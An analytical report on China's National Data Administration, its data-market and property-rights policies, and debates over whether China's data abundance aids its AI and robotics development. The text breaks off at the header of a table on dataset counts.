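# Western and International Analysis of China's National Data Administration and AI Data Policy

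## What the National Data Administration is, and how analysts first read it

The National Data Administration (NDA) is the Chinese government agency that promotes the sharing, trading and use of data. It opened in October 2023 under the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the economic planning ministry, and some English sources call it the National Data Bureau. Its work extends well beyond artificial intelligence (AI) to smart cities, digital public services and a national data market. But AI developers need data and China produces a great deal of it, so analysts in Europe and the United States have spent three years debating whether abundant data helps China build better AI systems, whether the agency can make that data usable for developers, and how far the programme extends the state's reach.

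Training data is what an AI system learns from. A developer feeds a program many examples, such as pages of text, labelled X-rays or hours of video from a factory floor, and the program repeatedly adjusts its internal numbers until it predicts them well. Chatbots learned mainly from the open web, which anyone could copy. Leading developers have now largely exhausted it, according to *The People's Republic of Data* (2026), a brief from the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission. Congress created the commission to study the security risks of the economic relationship with China. Firms and institutions hold the data that is still scarce, such as industrial records, paywalled databases, and readings from machines and sensors. Developers who want this data have to deal with whoever holds it, which gives governments an interest in who the holders are. Even before the AI boom, governments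 worried that foreign powers might want to read these records, because they describe citizens, companies and infrastructure.

### Data as a factor of production

In 2016 Chinese planners called data a "basic strategic resource". The Communist Party's Central Committee went further in 2019, adding data to its list of factors of production, the basic inputs of an economy. In April 2020 the Central Committee and the State Council, China's cabinet, formally listed it alongside land, labour, capital and technology.

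*China Wants to Put Data to Work as an Economic Resource* (2022), from DigiChina, a Stanford project that translates and analyses Chinese technology policy, explains the reasoning behind the label most clearly. An economy gains when data reaches the people who can do most with it. Unlike oil, data is not used up when a firm uses it, but its holder can still keep others from using it and often has good reason to. A large platform makes money from its records without selling them, and pricing those records would give antitrust officials a way to measure its market power. Chinese planners therefore assumed that some useful exchanges of data would never happen unless the state pushed for them. DigiChina also noted that a market needs clear rights, and that Chinese law had not settled who owns data.

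China set up controls on data before it set up a market for it. The Cybersecurity Law, passed in 2016, made the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) the coordinator of cybersecurity regulation across the government. Under the Data Security Law of 2021, officials sort data by its importance to the economy and national security, and the CAC regulates exports of what they class as "important data". The CAC also supervises the Personal Information Protection Law, passed the same year, which restricts what companies may do with information about individuals. The CAC is an unusual regulator. Nigel Cory, a digital trade consultant, explains in *Testimony before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission* (2026) that it grew out of the party's propaganda system and is both a party organ and a state agency.

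In the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's reading, Beijing made room for data sales only once it had the legal means to monitor them. The dates mostly support this, though the leadership had announced the economic aim in 2020, before two of the three laws existed. The controls also made some companies reluctant to share information with foreign customers. The China Project's *China's new National Data Bureau* gives the example of Chinese suppliers of metals for electronics after the Data Security Law took effect.

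### Three rights in place of one owner

The party and the State Council set out their plan for a data market in December 2022, in a twenty-point policy document that analysts call the Data Twenty Articles. It avoids the question of who owns data by dividing control of it into separate rights. *Opinions of the CCP Central Committee and the State Council on Constructing* (2023), a translation from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), lists three: the right to hold data, the right to process and use it, and the right to operate products made from it.

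A city bus company, for example, logs the card, the stop and the time whenever a passenger taps a card. The company has the right to hold those records. It can grant a software firm the right to process and use them, say to train a model that predicts crowding. If the firm then sells the forecasts to a taxi fleet, it is exercising the right to operate a data product. The bus company keeps its records and can grant a second firm the same right. None of this requires anyone to establish who owns the information that a particular passenger boarded at 8:14.

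Because the company in this example provides a public service, its trip records count as public data. The drafters preferred that outsiders receive models or checked results based on public data rather than the raw records, an approach they call "available but not visible". Use for public welfare may be free, but businesses may have to pay government-guided prices. The company may use passengers' personal information only as they have authorised, and people who generate data may obtain and copy it.

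All this is policy rather than statute. Cory, citing legal scholarship from late 2025, reports that Chinese laws and regulations still contain no concept of data property rights, even though the NDA had circulated draft definitions of them in January 2025. A bus company that licensed its records today would rely on a contract and official encouragement.

### The agency

In early 2023, too many bodies shared the job of putting the plan into practice. Jian Xu (2023), in *What does China’s newly launched National Data Bureau mean to China and*, counted about 15 government organisations involved in regulating data, plus 18 provincial data bureaus. Local governments had also opened dozens of data exchanges, which are marketplaces for datasets, though fewer, larger ones might have served better.

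On 5 March 2023 Premier Li Keqiang signed a reorganisation plan that included the creation of the National Data Administration, and the legislature approved it within the week. DigiChina's *Establishing the National Data Administration (March 2023)* (2023) contains the text. The CAC handed the new agency planning for "Digital China" (the programme to digitise the economy and government), along with digital public services, smart cities, and the exchange of information between departments and industries. The NDRC handed over its work on the digital economy, the national big data strategy, digital infrastructure and the rules for data as a factor of production. Responsibility for data security did not move, and the official explanation of the plan described overall stability in the existing security arrangements as a precondition of the change. The passages that create the agency do not mention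 artificial intelligence. The Star's *China launches new data agency as ambitions in AI and digital economy* reported that by November, a month after the agency opened, analysts were naming the growth of AI as a key driver behind it.

The NDA ranks as a deputy ministry, half a step below the ministries whose data it wants to pool. The Star's *Telecom veteran Liu appointed as China’s data bureau chief* (2023) noted that its first head, Liu Liehong, had chaired the state telecom operator China Unicom. He also had experience on the security side, as a deputy head of the CAC from 2018, according to SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards. Liu was still running the NDA in March 2026.

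Since October 2026 the NDA has had a commercial counterpart, the state-owned China National Data Group. Andrew Stokols (2026) writes in *China’s National Data Group 国家数据集团* that the agency sets policy and the company carries it out in the market. The company's general manager, Chen Ronghui, was previously a deputy head of the NDA.

### What analysts expected in 2023

The first press reports wrongly gave the agency power over data exports, the issue that mattered most to foreign companies. On 6 March 2023 the Wall Street Journal, citing people familiar with the matter, reported that China was about to create a top data regulator. Reuters relayed the details the same day, reporting that the bureau would set and enforce rules on how businesses collect and share data, and would decide whether multinationals could export the data that their Chinese operations generate. The plan that went to the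 legislature gave the agency no such power over exports. Even after the plan was published, Stephenson Harwood's *The PRC announces the creation of a new data regulator* (2023), a client note of 12 March, still said that the new body would rule on exports.

Analysts who worked from the text of the plan were more accurate. *A dedicated data regulator* (2023), by Trivium China, a consultancy that advises large companies on Chinese policy, said that the development duties would move and that data security would remain "firmly in CAC's territory". Tom Nunlist, a Trivium analyst, told the South China Morning Post much the same: the CAC would handle security, and the new agency would primarily handle "the development side of data governance". Cory later called this remark the most precise account of the split. Lawyers at Covington, writing on the firm's blog Inside Privacy (2023), also did not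 expect security or privacy to move, and warned companies that they would have one more regulator to deal with.

The China Project went further and interpreted the reform as a correction of the CAC's growing power. The CAC had expanded from online content into areas as distant as rural digitisation, and the reform reversed much of that expansion. If Xi Jinping had wanted a real data protection authority, it argued, he could have moved the security functions too. He left them divided among several regulators, so their security responsibilities would continue to overlap.

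Researchers at the policy institutes were more interested in what the leadership wanted data for than in how the new body was organised. The Wire China, a business magazine, collected several of their views that March. Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies (MERICS) in Berlin, whose researchers write largely for European governments and companies, contrasted China with both the EU and the United States. She said Chinese leaders see data as a solution to problems of governance, above all that of keeping the party-state in power. She said they had also come to think that private companies had too much control over data and took too much of the benefit, and that they wanted the state to act as the intermediary. Graham Webster, who edits DigiChina and reads the policy texts closely, saw policy shift in 2020 from focusing on security to trying to balance security with economic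 use. Ngor Luong, then at CSET, the Georgetown centre that studies what emerging technology means for national security, discussed the Southeast Asian governments that were considering China's approach as a model for their own digital economies.

Xu, a media scholar at Deakin University in Australia, gave one of the first academic readings, which falls between those of the press and Trivium. In Xu's view, the CAC and the new agency would be "two wings" of data governance, one for security and one for the economy, but the boundary between them was unclear. Xu thought the new agency would probably take over some of the CAC's security work and that the two might issue policies together.

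### Which expectations held

The CAC kept its authority over data exports. In March 2024 it issued new rules on sending data abroad, which mostly loosened the old ones. The threshold for a full security assessment of personal information exports, for example, rose from 100,000 people to one million. The CAC also issued the later rules on certifying transfers, jointly with the market regulator. So the Journal's sources were wrong about this power, and Nunlist was right about which agency would handle security. But the 2024 rules also show that the two agencies' work doesn't divide neatly into security and business. Easing exports helps business, which on paper sounds like the NDA's job, but the CAC did it because the agency with legal authority over a rule is the one that acts, whatever the rule's purpose.

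Cory testified in April 2026 to the Commission, whose members want to know where China's data policy threatens the United States. He accepts Nunlist's division but thinks it understates the friction that followed. The CAC's mandate is to secure data and the NDA's is to circulate it, and no body below the CAC can settle a conflict between them. His main example is the CAC's January 2026 draft on classifying financial data, which introduced a category called "Sensitive General Data" and in effect displaced the People's Bank of China's five-tier scheme. Cory takes this as evidence that the CAC will not leave development to the NDA.

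The example only weakly supports the claim, because the body that lost ground in January was the central bank. The NDA is affected only indirectly. A bank can share or sell only what the classification allows, so whoever draws up the categories also decides how much financial data the NDA has to work with. That is a good reason to expect the two agencies to quarrel, but it is not evidence that they have. The founding texts give firmer support to Cory's broader point that development gives way when it conflicts with security. The Data Twenty Articles make national data security a precondition of the whole scheme, and the officials who explained the 2023 reorganisation also called it a precondition.

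Xu's guess about security work has come partly true. On 26 November 2026 the NDA published draft rules on data for AI and asked for public comment. *国家数据局拟进一步完善数据规则赋能人工智能创新发展* (高, 2026), a report from the state news agency, lists among the twelve measures a system for controlling risks in the output of AI companies' products, and arrangements for liability and security when data changes hands. The CAC has lost no authority, but the NDA is now writing its own security provisions for data circulation.

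The same draft bears out a forecast that drew less notice in 2023, when a person familiar with Chinese regulatory thinking told Reuters that the bureau would write the rules on data property rights, circulation, pricing and trading. In the draft, the NDA proposes to apply the property rights system to the data that developers use to train and run AI models, and to encourage developers to pay for that data.

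## Does China's abundance of data give it an advantage in AI?

The best-known version of the data advantage claim comes from Kai-Fu Lee, a venture capitalist who used to run Google's business in China. In *AI Superpowers* (2018), Lee wrote that if data is the new oil, "China is the new Saudi Arabia". A year earlier, he and Paul Triolo of the Eurasia Group, a political risk consultancy, had argued that a very good scientist with a lot of data will beat a brilliant one with little. According to Axios' *New paper* (2017), their evidence came largely from phone use, with Chinese consumers using phones to pay for goods fifty times as much as Americans did and to order food ten times as much. The idea soon reached strategy papers, including one for the Belfer Center in which Graham Allison of Harvard counted data collection among the advantages that had put China on course to overtake the United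 States in AI within a decade.

China's abundance of data gives it an advantage in AI only if four things are true. China must generate more data than its rivals, its developers must have access to that data, the data must be the kind that AI systems need, and more of it must make those systems better. Lee argued mostly about volume and access. Portside's review of his book mentions looser privacy rules, street cameras and the amount of data that apps like WeChat record. Lee relied on a slogan, "there's no data like more data", to link data to better AI.

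### The early objections

Matt Sheehan's *Much Ado About Data* (2019), published by the Paulson Institute's think tank MacroPolo, examined what it means for a country to have "more" data. Sheehan compared data to labour, where workers' skills and mobility matter as much as their number. He split data into five dimensions and judged which country led on each. His verdict on quantity was mixed, and the South China Morning Post's *Think China's data is an unbeatable AI advantage?* summarised it as a tie.

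| Dimension | What it covers | Ahead in 2019 | Sheehan's reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantity | How many users supply data | Tie | WeChat had 1.1 billion users, mostly in China; Facebook had 2.3 billion worldwide |
| Depth | How much of each person's life the data covers | China | Phones recorded meals, bike trips and appointments as well as searches |
| Quality | Accuracy, and storage that machines can read | United States | American hospitals, companies and agencies had digitised earlier and kept more reliable records |
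| Diversity | The range of people and settings | United States | American platforms had users of many languages and ethnicities |
| Access | Data from public spaces | China | City governments shared camera feeds with companies |

Sheehan called these scores a "relatively subjective" snapshot, and he measured none of them. The framework is still useful because different products need different kinds of data. A shopping app benefits from depth, while a face recognition system trained on a billion Chinese faces may still fail in Norway because its data lacks diversity. Sheehan put China ahead on access, but he warned that many of the cameras had no AI and that many cities could not combine the footage.

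Samm Sacks, who studied China's digital economy at the think tank New America, thought that computing power, talent and the kind of data might matter as much as the amount. Sacks also worried about how people in Washington used the claim that abundant data gave China an advantage. If lawmakers believed that China was winning because its companies could collect anything, they might drop privacy legislation for fear of handicapping American companies.

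The comparison of data to oil fails because a dataset is useful only for some tasks. Labelled X-rays, for example, don't help train a translation system. Jason Matheny, then director of CSET, said that data is not "a general-purpose resource". CSET's *The Question of Comparative Advantage in Artificial Intelligence* concluded that neither China nor the United States had a general advantage and that one could compare them only sector by sector. *Messier than Oil* (2020), also from CSET, proposed that for any given use, the country ahead is the one that first has the relevant data stored, cleaned, labelled and ready to train a model. For AI that reads chest scans, a country with a hundred thousand labelled scans would therefore lead one with ten million that had not been digitised or labelled.

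The CSET researchers also thought it unlikely that Chinese shopping and payment data would improve Chinese weapons, as some feared. They argued that military systems need data from the environments where they will operate, and that commercial data and models transfer poorly to them.

### What police data did for facial-recognition companies

These objections were theoretical, but *Data-intensive Innovation and the State* (Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman, 2022) measured what happened when Chinese companies got more data. A company that builds facial recognition needs video of many faces from many angles. Chinese police forces hold a great deal of such video, and a company usually gets access to it by winning a police contract.

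A contract also brings money, reputation and political connections, so the three economists compared companies that all had one. They called a first contract "data-rich" if the prefecture (the tier of government below a province) had more high-resolution cameras per resident than the median at the time, and "data-scarce" if it had fewer. Of 919 companies with police contracts, 387 had data-rich first contracts and 532 had data-scarce ones. The economists counted the software products each company registered with the industry ministry in each half-year before and after the contract. They adjusted for fixed differences between companies and for industry-wide trends.

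After three years, a data-rich contract had led to about 1.9 more commercial products than a data-scarce one, or 20.2% of the level before the contract, and 2.9 more products for government customers, a rise of 51.9%. In Harvard Magazine's *Authoritarian Regimes’ AI Innovation Advantage* (2022), Yang suggests why police work didn't pull engineers away from commercial products: the same algorithm can serve both kinds of customer.

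The companies that won the better contracts tended to be older and better funded, but this does not seem to explain the result. The two groups' output was not diverging beforehand, and the result held when the economists adjusted for age, funding and earlier output, and when they left out Beijing and Shanghai.

The extra data had a real but modest effect compared with the contract itself. By the paper's coefficients, commercial output rose by about 5.8 products in the three years after a data-scarce contract and by about 7.7 after a data-rich one, so roughly three-quarters of the growth came without the extra data. The economists also inferred access from the number of cameras and did not observe what data the companies received. The study is good evidence that in facial recognition, access to more data leads to more products, but because it compared Chinese companies with one another, it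 cannot show that they outperform American ones because of that access.

It also doesn't contradict CSET on military AI. Recognizing a face in a police video is nearly the same task as recognizing one in a shop, so what a model learns from one carries over to the other. But access to data seems to be more of a bottleneck than Lee allowed. Beraja and colleagues quote Li Keqiang, the former premier, as saying that government agencies controlled 80% of China's data. A company without a government contract presumably saw little of it.

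### The shortage of Chinese text

Lee and his critics were thinking of systems that recognise faces, recommend purchases or steer cars. Language models need a huge amount of varied text, and China started at a disadvantage there. Roach (2023), an economist who teaches at Yale, noted within months of ChatGPT's release that China had counted on abundant data and weak privacy protection, but that language models benefit from the free flow of ideas.

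Two figures for the shortage of Chinese-language data differ by a factor of four. A chart by the consultancy Sinolytics in Table.Media's *AI* (2024) puts Chinese at 5.2% of Common Crawl, an open archive of web pages that developers widely use for training, and English at 43.2%. The Next Web's *China's new AI bottleneck isn't chips* (2026) reported in August that Chinese makes up 1.3% of global web content, compared with about 49% for English.

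The lower figure comes from W3Techs' *Historical trends in the usage statistics of content languages for websites*, which measures the share of websites rather than of content, so a site with a billion pages counts the same as a site with ten. Common Crawl counts documents, recording the main language of each page that its crawler collected. English has a fairly similar share on both measures, but Chinese has a larger share of pages than of websites, most likely because Chinese text sits on fewer, larger sites, though the crawler's own choices may also play a part. Multilingual sites, which OBDILCI's *WWW State of Multilingualism* estimates make up 15% of all websites, complicate the comparison further. The page count is more useful for anyone training a model, but it doesn't measure the quality of the pages and leaves out everything that a crawler can't reach.

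Much of Chinese online life falls into that gap because it takes place inside apps. WeChat and Douyin, TikTok's Chinese counterpart, do not share their data with outside developers, according to The Next Web. Their owners, Tencent and ByteDance, can train on it, but start-ups can't. So the depth of data that Sheehan credited to China in 2019 belongs to a few companies. Public records are also hard to get. Sinolytics noted that in 2024 the authorities restricted access to court documents to people who work in the judicial system.

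*Two Loops* (Luong 2026), a working paper for the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, adds that censors constantly delete Chinese web pages and that foreign data providers may block Chinese users. It also cites Tang Jie, a co-founder of the AI company Z.ai, who wrote in the *People's Daily* in April 2025 that China's high-quality data was "fragmented and scattered" and a leading bottleneck for Chinese models. Tang has an interest in saying so, since Chinese AI companies want the government to release more data, but the complaint fits the other evidence.

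Companies have found ways around the shortage. According to Sinolytics, ByteDance was reportedly paying people to hold conversations from set prompts, Baidu had opened data-processing bases in small cities where wages are low, and Alibaba was experimenting with text generated by its own models. The NDA's June 2026 plan for national training datasets is the government's response to the same problem.

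### How Chinese models came close anyway

Chinese language models perform almost as well as American ones, though they would lag far behind if a country's stock of text determined how good its models were. In January 2026 Kimi K2.5, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, scored 47 on a composite index of model ability, level with OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and at about a quarter of the price. Kimi is an open-weight model, so anyone can download the internal numbers produced by training. Luong judged in March that the closed American models were still slightly ahead by most measures.

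Part of the explanation is that Chinese developers can get English text as easily as American ones. A shortage of Chinese-language pages limits what a model can learn about China and how well it writes Chinese, but it should matter much less for mathematics or programming. Alibaba trained Qwen3-Max on 36 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), and its Qwen models handle 119 languages.

The NDA reports that Chinese makes up 60–80% of the training data of most domestic models, far more than its share of Common Crawl. If the figure is right, developers either leave most of the available English text unused or have a lot of Chinese text from outside the open web. The figure may also describe the many smaller models that Chinese companies build for domestic customers better than it describes the few near the frontier.

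Much of the remaining progress by Chinese AI companies came from better techniques. DeepSeek popularised large open models that save computing power by using only the relevant part of the model for each piece of text. It also helped to popularise models that work through a problem in steps before answering. Because Chinese companies publish their models' weights, they can improve one another's models without paying to train from scratch. Chinese labs have also reportedly trained on the outputs of US models.

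All this weakens the assumption that more data makes better AI. Developers have found that models improve predictably when data, computing power and parameters increase together, so extra data helps much less without the chips to process it. By Luong's figures, xAI used about 33 times as much computing power to train Grok 4 as Alibaba used for Qwen3-Max, a gap that more Chinese text would not have closed.

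Sheehan foresaw another reason in 2019. He pointed to AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that learned by playing against itself, and warned that if such methods spread, data would lose value relative to advanced chips and research talent. They have since spread, and developers now improve a model's reasoning by having it attempt math and coding problems whose answers a program can check. For this, they need good problems more than they need more text.

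Data still matters. American labs buy labelled and curated collections, and Anthropic bought and scanned millions of printed books. But individual companies buying specific data is very different from the national reserve that Lee had in mind.

### Factories and robots

In the newest version of the claim, *Two Loops*, Luong argues that China's lasting advantage will come from its factories rather than from shoppers' data or text. A manufacturer takes a free open-weight model, adapts a small version to one job, such as spotting defects on a production line, and runs it on cheap hardware at the site. This produces records that exist nowhere on the web. Engineers use them to improve the model, which can then do harder jobs that produce richer records. None of this requires the most advanced chips, so American export controls would do little to stop it.

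Diane Staheli of MIT Lincoln Laboratory told the commission that such records might be so valuable because each action in a factory or warehouse could come with its own label, such as whether a robot completed its task or an inspection caught a defect (*Chinese Data Strategy and Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Staheli also thinks that China can pool data more easily, partly because its privacy limits are weaker. American organisations might together hold more or better data but find it harder to combine because they treat it as a trade secret.

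The loop is plausible, but the evidence that it is already operating is weak. Luong's main example is a factory in Guangdong, where AI using high-definition cameras cut equipment repairs by 20% and saved a little over one million yuan ($140,000) a year. These savings don't show that the factory's data helped improve a later model, the step the argument depends on. Staheli's and Cory's testimonies don't add independent support, because both cite *Two Loops* for the mechanism.

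Robots are the hardest case because they need records of movement, touch and force that hardly exist yet. Cory calls this data, rather than computing power, the bottleneck in training them. By his count, Chinese authorities had announced more than 40 state-funded centres for collecting robot data by December 2025, and about two dozen were running. SiliconANGLE (2026) gives the same numbers and credits them to the news site Rest of World. At a centre in Hubei province, human operators guide close to 100 humanoid robots as they fold clothes and wipe tables hundreds of times a day. AgiBot, a robot maker, makes about 50,000 such recordings a day at its own site.

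This is a big effort, and the United States has nothing like it. But it differs from the loop in Luong's paper. If ordinary work in Chinese factories already produced the data that robots need, nobody would have to build mock living rooms and pay people to fold shirts in them. MERICS's *Embodied AI* helps explain why this is necessary. China produced 556,000 industrial robots in 2025 but only 12,800 humanoids, and most of the robots in its factories are fixed machines that perform one task.

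For now, China has cheap labour and public money, which rivals can partly match. Rest of World reports that the retailer JD.com and the local government of Suqian plan to gather 10 million hours of training data in two years, partly from residents who film their own housework. A woman in Shandong province earns 20 yuan ($3) an hour for filming hers. American companies buy similar recordings from workers in developing countries. Some Chinese factory owners don't want to take part because they fear that the cameras and wrist sensors will slow their workers.

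Pooling the data is also harder than Staheli's testimony suggests. Cory points to a November 2024 standard from the industry ministry on how companies should format and label robot data so that others can use it. But in 2026 MERICS still found little standardisation in hardware or software, which makes datasets difficult to share.

eWeek's *China Opens ‘Robot Schools’ to Prepare Humanoids for Work, Home Tasks* relays the most favourable figure on whether this data has improved robots, a 95% success rate that some training centres report on tasks that humanoids could hardly do a few years ago. But the centres are assessing their own robots, and a robot that folds a shirt in the room where it practised may not manage it in an unfamiliar one. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes a team of UBTech humanoids at the carmaker Zeekr that has lifted boxes, assembled parts and checked quality using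 a model derived from DeepSeek's R1. That supports Luong's point that open models help companies put robots to work. However, UBTech's founder says that humanoids in Chinese factories are still only half as efficient as people.

In The Standard's *China's embodied AI boom fuels demand for human-collected training data*, from August 2026, Zhu Kai, who manages the country's largest humanoid training centre, says that China shipped 23,000 humanoids in the first half of the year and that fewer than 5% of them can do practical work on a production line. He blames a shortage of good real-world data. As the head of a training centre, he has an interest in saying so, but his account is hard to reconcile with the idea that China has a data advantage in robots. It also means the loop gets little useful data, since robots that can't do useful work don't produce useful records of it.

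Marco Wang of the research firm Interact Analysis told Rest of World that the United States leads in talent and robot models while China leads in hardware and "the data ecosystem". Fortune (2026) describes much the same split and adds that some experts think demand for humanoid robots lags behind the capacity to build them. Alan Fern, a robotics professor at Oregon State University, doubts that robots will improve with sheer volume of data, as language models did. Developers are assuming they will, but Fern calls the idea "very unproven".

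Some Chinese robot makers also use simulation to avoid relying entirely on recorded data. Galbot prefers simulated data to recordings, and Unitree teaches its robots complex movements in simulation. Both use software from Nvidia, the American chipmaker. If simulation proves good enough to train robots, data from real factories will be worth much less, and Chinese companies will depend more on an American supplier.

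## Is the agency producing data that AI developers can use?

Chinese developers complain of a data shortage even though the country has plenty of data, so the NDA's task is to get the holders to share it. The whole economy may gain when data circulates, but DigiChina warned in February 2022 that making data easier to trade won't by itself persuade the companies with the best data to offer it.

The state can force companies to share their data, and DigiChina expected that some pressure would raise productivity. Ant Group, the payments company, had already agreed to feed its consumer credit records into a system that the central bank controls. However, companies collect data partly to gain an edge over competitors, and they may collect less if those competitors get it too. DigiChina compared this to the Laffer curve, the idea that raising taxes above a certain rate reduces tax revenue. It did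 not estimate where the equivalent point lies for data.

The NDA has mostly relied on incentives. On the Trivium China Podcast in July 2026, Kendra Schaefer, who heads Trivium's technology research, explained these by comparing data with land. Someone buying an acre of forest can browse listings, check what similar plots cost, borrow against the land and register the deed, but none of this is easy for someone buying up-to-date records of where shipping containers are. Beijing is trying to create similar listings, prices, loans and registers for data.

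### Data exchanges

China's first data exchanges, which opened from about 2014, failed. *Better Governance to Unleash the Value of Data* (He and Arcesati, 2023) reports that the best-known exchange, in Guiyang, was trading less than 5 million yuan a year by 2020, against a target of 20 billion. Buyers and sellers did not trust each other, and nobody knew what data was worth or who had the right to sell it.

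Cities have opened a second generation of data exchanges since 2021, mostly state-owned. Besides listing products, these exchanges vet the seller, get a law firm to check that the sale is legal, and often suggest a price. In Shenzhen, for example, the state power company sells banks an analysis of how much electricity a business uses and whether it pays its bills. The Bank of Ningbo used this analysis to approve a loan to an electronics manufacturer.

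But officials arranged many of these deals, and most of the active buyers and sellers were state-owned or had close government ties. He and Arcesati couldn't tell how much of the participation was voluntary. Little seems to have changed since. Trivium China's *Data exchanges are still a state-driven effort* (2024) came to the conclusion in its title a year later, and Schaefer said in 2026 that most of the companies listing data were still state-owned.

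Some exchanges sell data for AI. He and Arcesati found that 261 of the Shanxi exchange's 381 products were AI-related, including recordings of 5,300 people talking to their cars in Cantonese, Sichuanese and Taiwanese-accented Mandarin. The Beijing exchange helped arrange a 2022 deal between Holomatic, a self-driving start-up, and Speechocean, a data company. Holomatic's engineers drove around recording video of the roads, and Speechocean labelled more than 100,000 frames of it. Holomatic got useful labels for its own data, but no other developer gained access to any data through the deal.

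Figures for the share of China's data trade that exchanges handle differ widely. In an August 2026 brief, staff of the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission cite Ran Guo, a researcher at the Asia Society Policy Institute, for a rise in the share of transactions passing through official exchanges or registered with them, from under 5% in 2021 to around 20% in 2024. Other figures in the brief imply a much lower share. In 2023, Guiyang traded 2 billion yuan, Shenzhen 5 billion, Shanghai 1.1 billion and Beijing 2 billion. The total, 10.1 billion yuan, is about 5% of a national market that the staff put at over 200 billion yuan a year.

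Timing explains part of the gap. The 200 billion is close to a state-backed research centre's forecast for 2025, and the same centre put the market at 81.5 billion in 2021. If the market grew at a steady rate between those years, it was worth about 127 billion in 2023, and the four exchanges had about 8% of it. China has more than 20 exchanges, so the smaller ones add to that share. Much of the rest may come from deals that companies agree privately and then register with an exchange, which count towards the 20%. The 20% may also refer to the number of deals rather than their value.

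None of these figures is very reliable. The commission's staff could not open the websites of many exchanges, and they warn that Chinese sources often mix up annual and cumulative totals and don't say whether they include registered deals. Estimates of the whole market are no more reliable. The research centre's figures imply growth of about 25% a year from 2021 to 2025, while the Shanghai Data Exchange projected 46.5%, according to CTILS's *A Preliminary Discussion on International Rules for Data Trade* (2025). Over four years, the market would grow to 2.4 times its size at the first rate and 4.6 times at the second. However, all the estimates show most trade taking place outside the exchanges, in private contracts.

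### Public data

Government data should be easier to release, since the state can order its own departments to publish it. By 2025, local and provincial governments had put 478,205 open datasets online, according to a Fudan University count cited by the commission's staff. The American government's open data site had 363,521 datasets in August 2026.

He and Arcesati cite a 2023 paper from a government think tank which found that nearly 85% of the data on such platforms was incomplete. They add that most departments had set up their platforms only to satisfy their superiors and that many rarely updated them. The 85% figure can't be combined with the dataset count to estimate how many datasets are usable, because the two figures are two years apart and completeness is a poor guide to usefulness for AI. A patchy archive of medical scans could be more useful for training a model than a complete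 list of licensed restaurants.

In March 2025 the NDA opened a national register where government bodies list their data. Trivium China's *Can state data make China’s AI industry more competitive?* (2025) noted that officials had planned such platforms long before the boom in generative AI, but that the excitement around DeepSeek had made them keener to supply AI companies. By July 2026 the register held nearly 300,000 entries, according to the state-run Economic Information Daily. Developers can use these entries to find out what data exists, but they still have to obtain it. MLex's *China to unlock government data to fuel AI, emerging industries* (2026) reported that in August the NDA said it would hold departments more accountable for developing their data, which suggests that some were still reluctant to do so.

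Departments have some reason to hesitate, because the law is unclear about who may sell what. In December 2024, Fuling, a district of Chongqing, suspended its first public tenders for digital assets. Cory cites lawyers who attributed the suspension to a lack of legal guidance about transferring public data, unclear rules on ownership and privacy, and hidden compliance risks. The three separate rights in the Data Twenty Articles were meant to avoid the ownership problem, and He and Arcesati thought this had already increased trading. But the commission's staff point out that without clear ownership, a company that builds a business on data can't be sure its rights will last.

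In July 2026, the NDA published trial guidelines for a register of data rights. Reviewers examine how an applicant collected or processed its data, then confirm its right to hold, use or manage that data. Schaefer expects that companies that trade or use data will probably have to deal with the register within three to five years.

### Data as a financial asset

The Ministry of Finance has tried to give companies a reason to value their data. Under international and American accounting rules, a company that spends ten million yuan compiling a dataset records the money as an expense, and the dataset never appears on its balance sheet. Since January 2024, a Chinese company has been able to record the dataset as an asset worth ten million yuan and then try to borrow against it.

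By December 2025, 136 listed companies had recorded 3.8 billion yuan of data, an average of 28 million each. Ding explains in *China's Rush to Financialize Data Runs Ahead of the Market*, a report for the business magazine Caixin, that the sums are small because most companies value data at what it cost to produce. Cost is a poor guide to what the data could earn or sell for, and there are too few sales to find out. Banks have therefore lent cautiously. Schaefer gives the example of a 1.3 million yuan loan that Huaxia Bank made to a smart-city company in Chongqing in 2024, after a data trading platform had certified the value of the company's data.

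The companies that local governments use to borrow money found a bigger opportunity in selling securities backed by data. According to the commission staff's figures, total issuance had reached 20 billion yuan by May 2026, compared with 5 billion in all of 2025. The income from an asset normally repays investors in such securities, but here most of the repayment depended on other income, and outside guarantees often reassured investors. The first widely recognised issue got its AAA rating largely because a bank guaranteed it.

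In June 2026 regulators stopped approving new issues because they worried that local governments were using data to get around limits on their debt. Ding describes one borrower in Zhejiang province that hoped to raise money on its car parks' traffic and payment records but was held up by legal compliance. Li Yongzhuo, a lawyer who advises on such deals, told Caixin that companies won't openly trade their most valuable data and that the data in circulation is worth little. DigiChina had predicted much the same in 2022.

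The boom did little for AI developers in any case. A company can borrow against its parking records without letting anyone else see them.

### Datasets for training AI

The NDA's sector programme, "Data Factor ×", runs from 2024 to 2026. The multiplication sign stands for the idea that data makes other inputs more productive. By July 2026 the agency had published 417 model cases and 760 guides to possible uses. Trivium China's *NDA marries Data Elements x and AI Plus* (2026) reported that in April 2026 the agency released a draft plan combining this programme with "AI Plus", Beijing's strategy for spreading AI through the economy.

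The final plan, dated 3 June 2026, calls for datasets in 19 sectors, including farming, health care and public security, and in five newer areas such as autonomous driving and embodied AI. Hoffman (2026), in *Databases Centralized for AI Development*, a paper for the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research institute, explains that the NDA defines a "high-quality dataset" as one that developers can train a model on directly and that improves the model's performance. The official standards, which also include political criteria, sort datasets into three tiers. The top tier contains specialist knowledge from organisations' internal systems, which developers can't get from the web. The standards rate this data as highly sensitive, so it is likely to be the hardest to share.

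Trivium China's *NDA’s sectoral AI datasets plan gets less ambitious* (2026) judged that the final plan was less ambitious than the draft and that the authorities seemed to be struggling with intellectual property. A hospital's or publisher's right to hold and license a collection doesn't settle whether a developer may train on the copyrighted articles in it. According to MLex's *China to refine data rules for AI model training under new plan* (2026), the authorities promised in the plan to refine the rules on training data. The NDA's November 2026 rules are a further attempt to do this, but they are still a draft.

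The official totals have grown very quickly. The NDA's count for June 2025 comes from Hoffman, and the March 2026 count comes from the state news agency Xinhua. The June 2026 figures are from Xinhua's *China builds around 120,000 high-quality datasets* (2026), and the August figures are from the technology news site IT之家's *国家数据局：全国已建成高质量数据集超 12.6 万个，总体量超 1815PB* (2026). The last column is calculated by division.

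| Date | High-quality datasets | Total volume (petabytes) | Average size (terabytes) |
|---|---|---|---|
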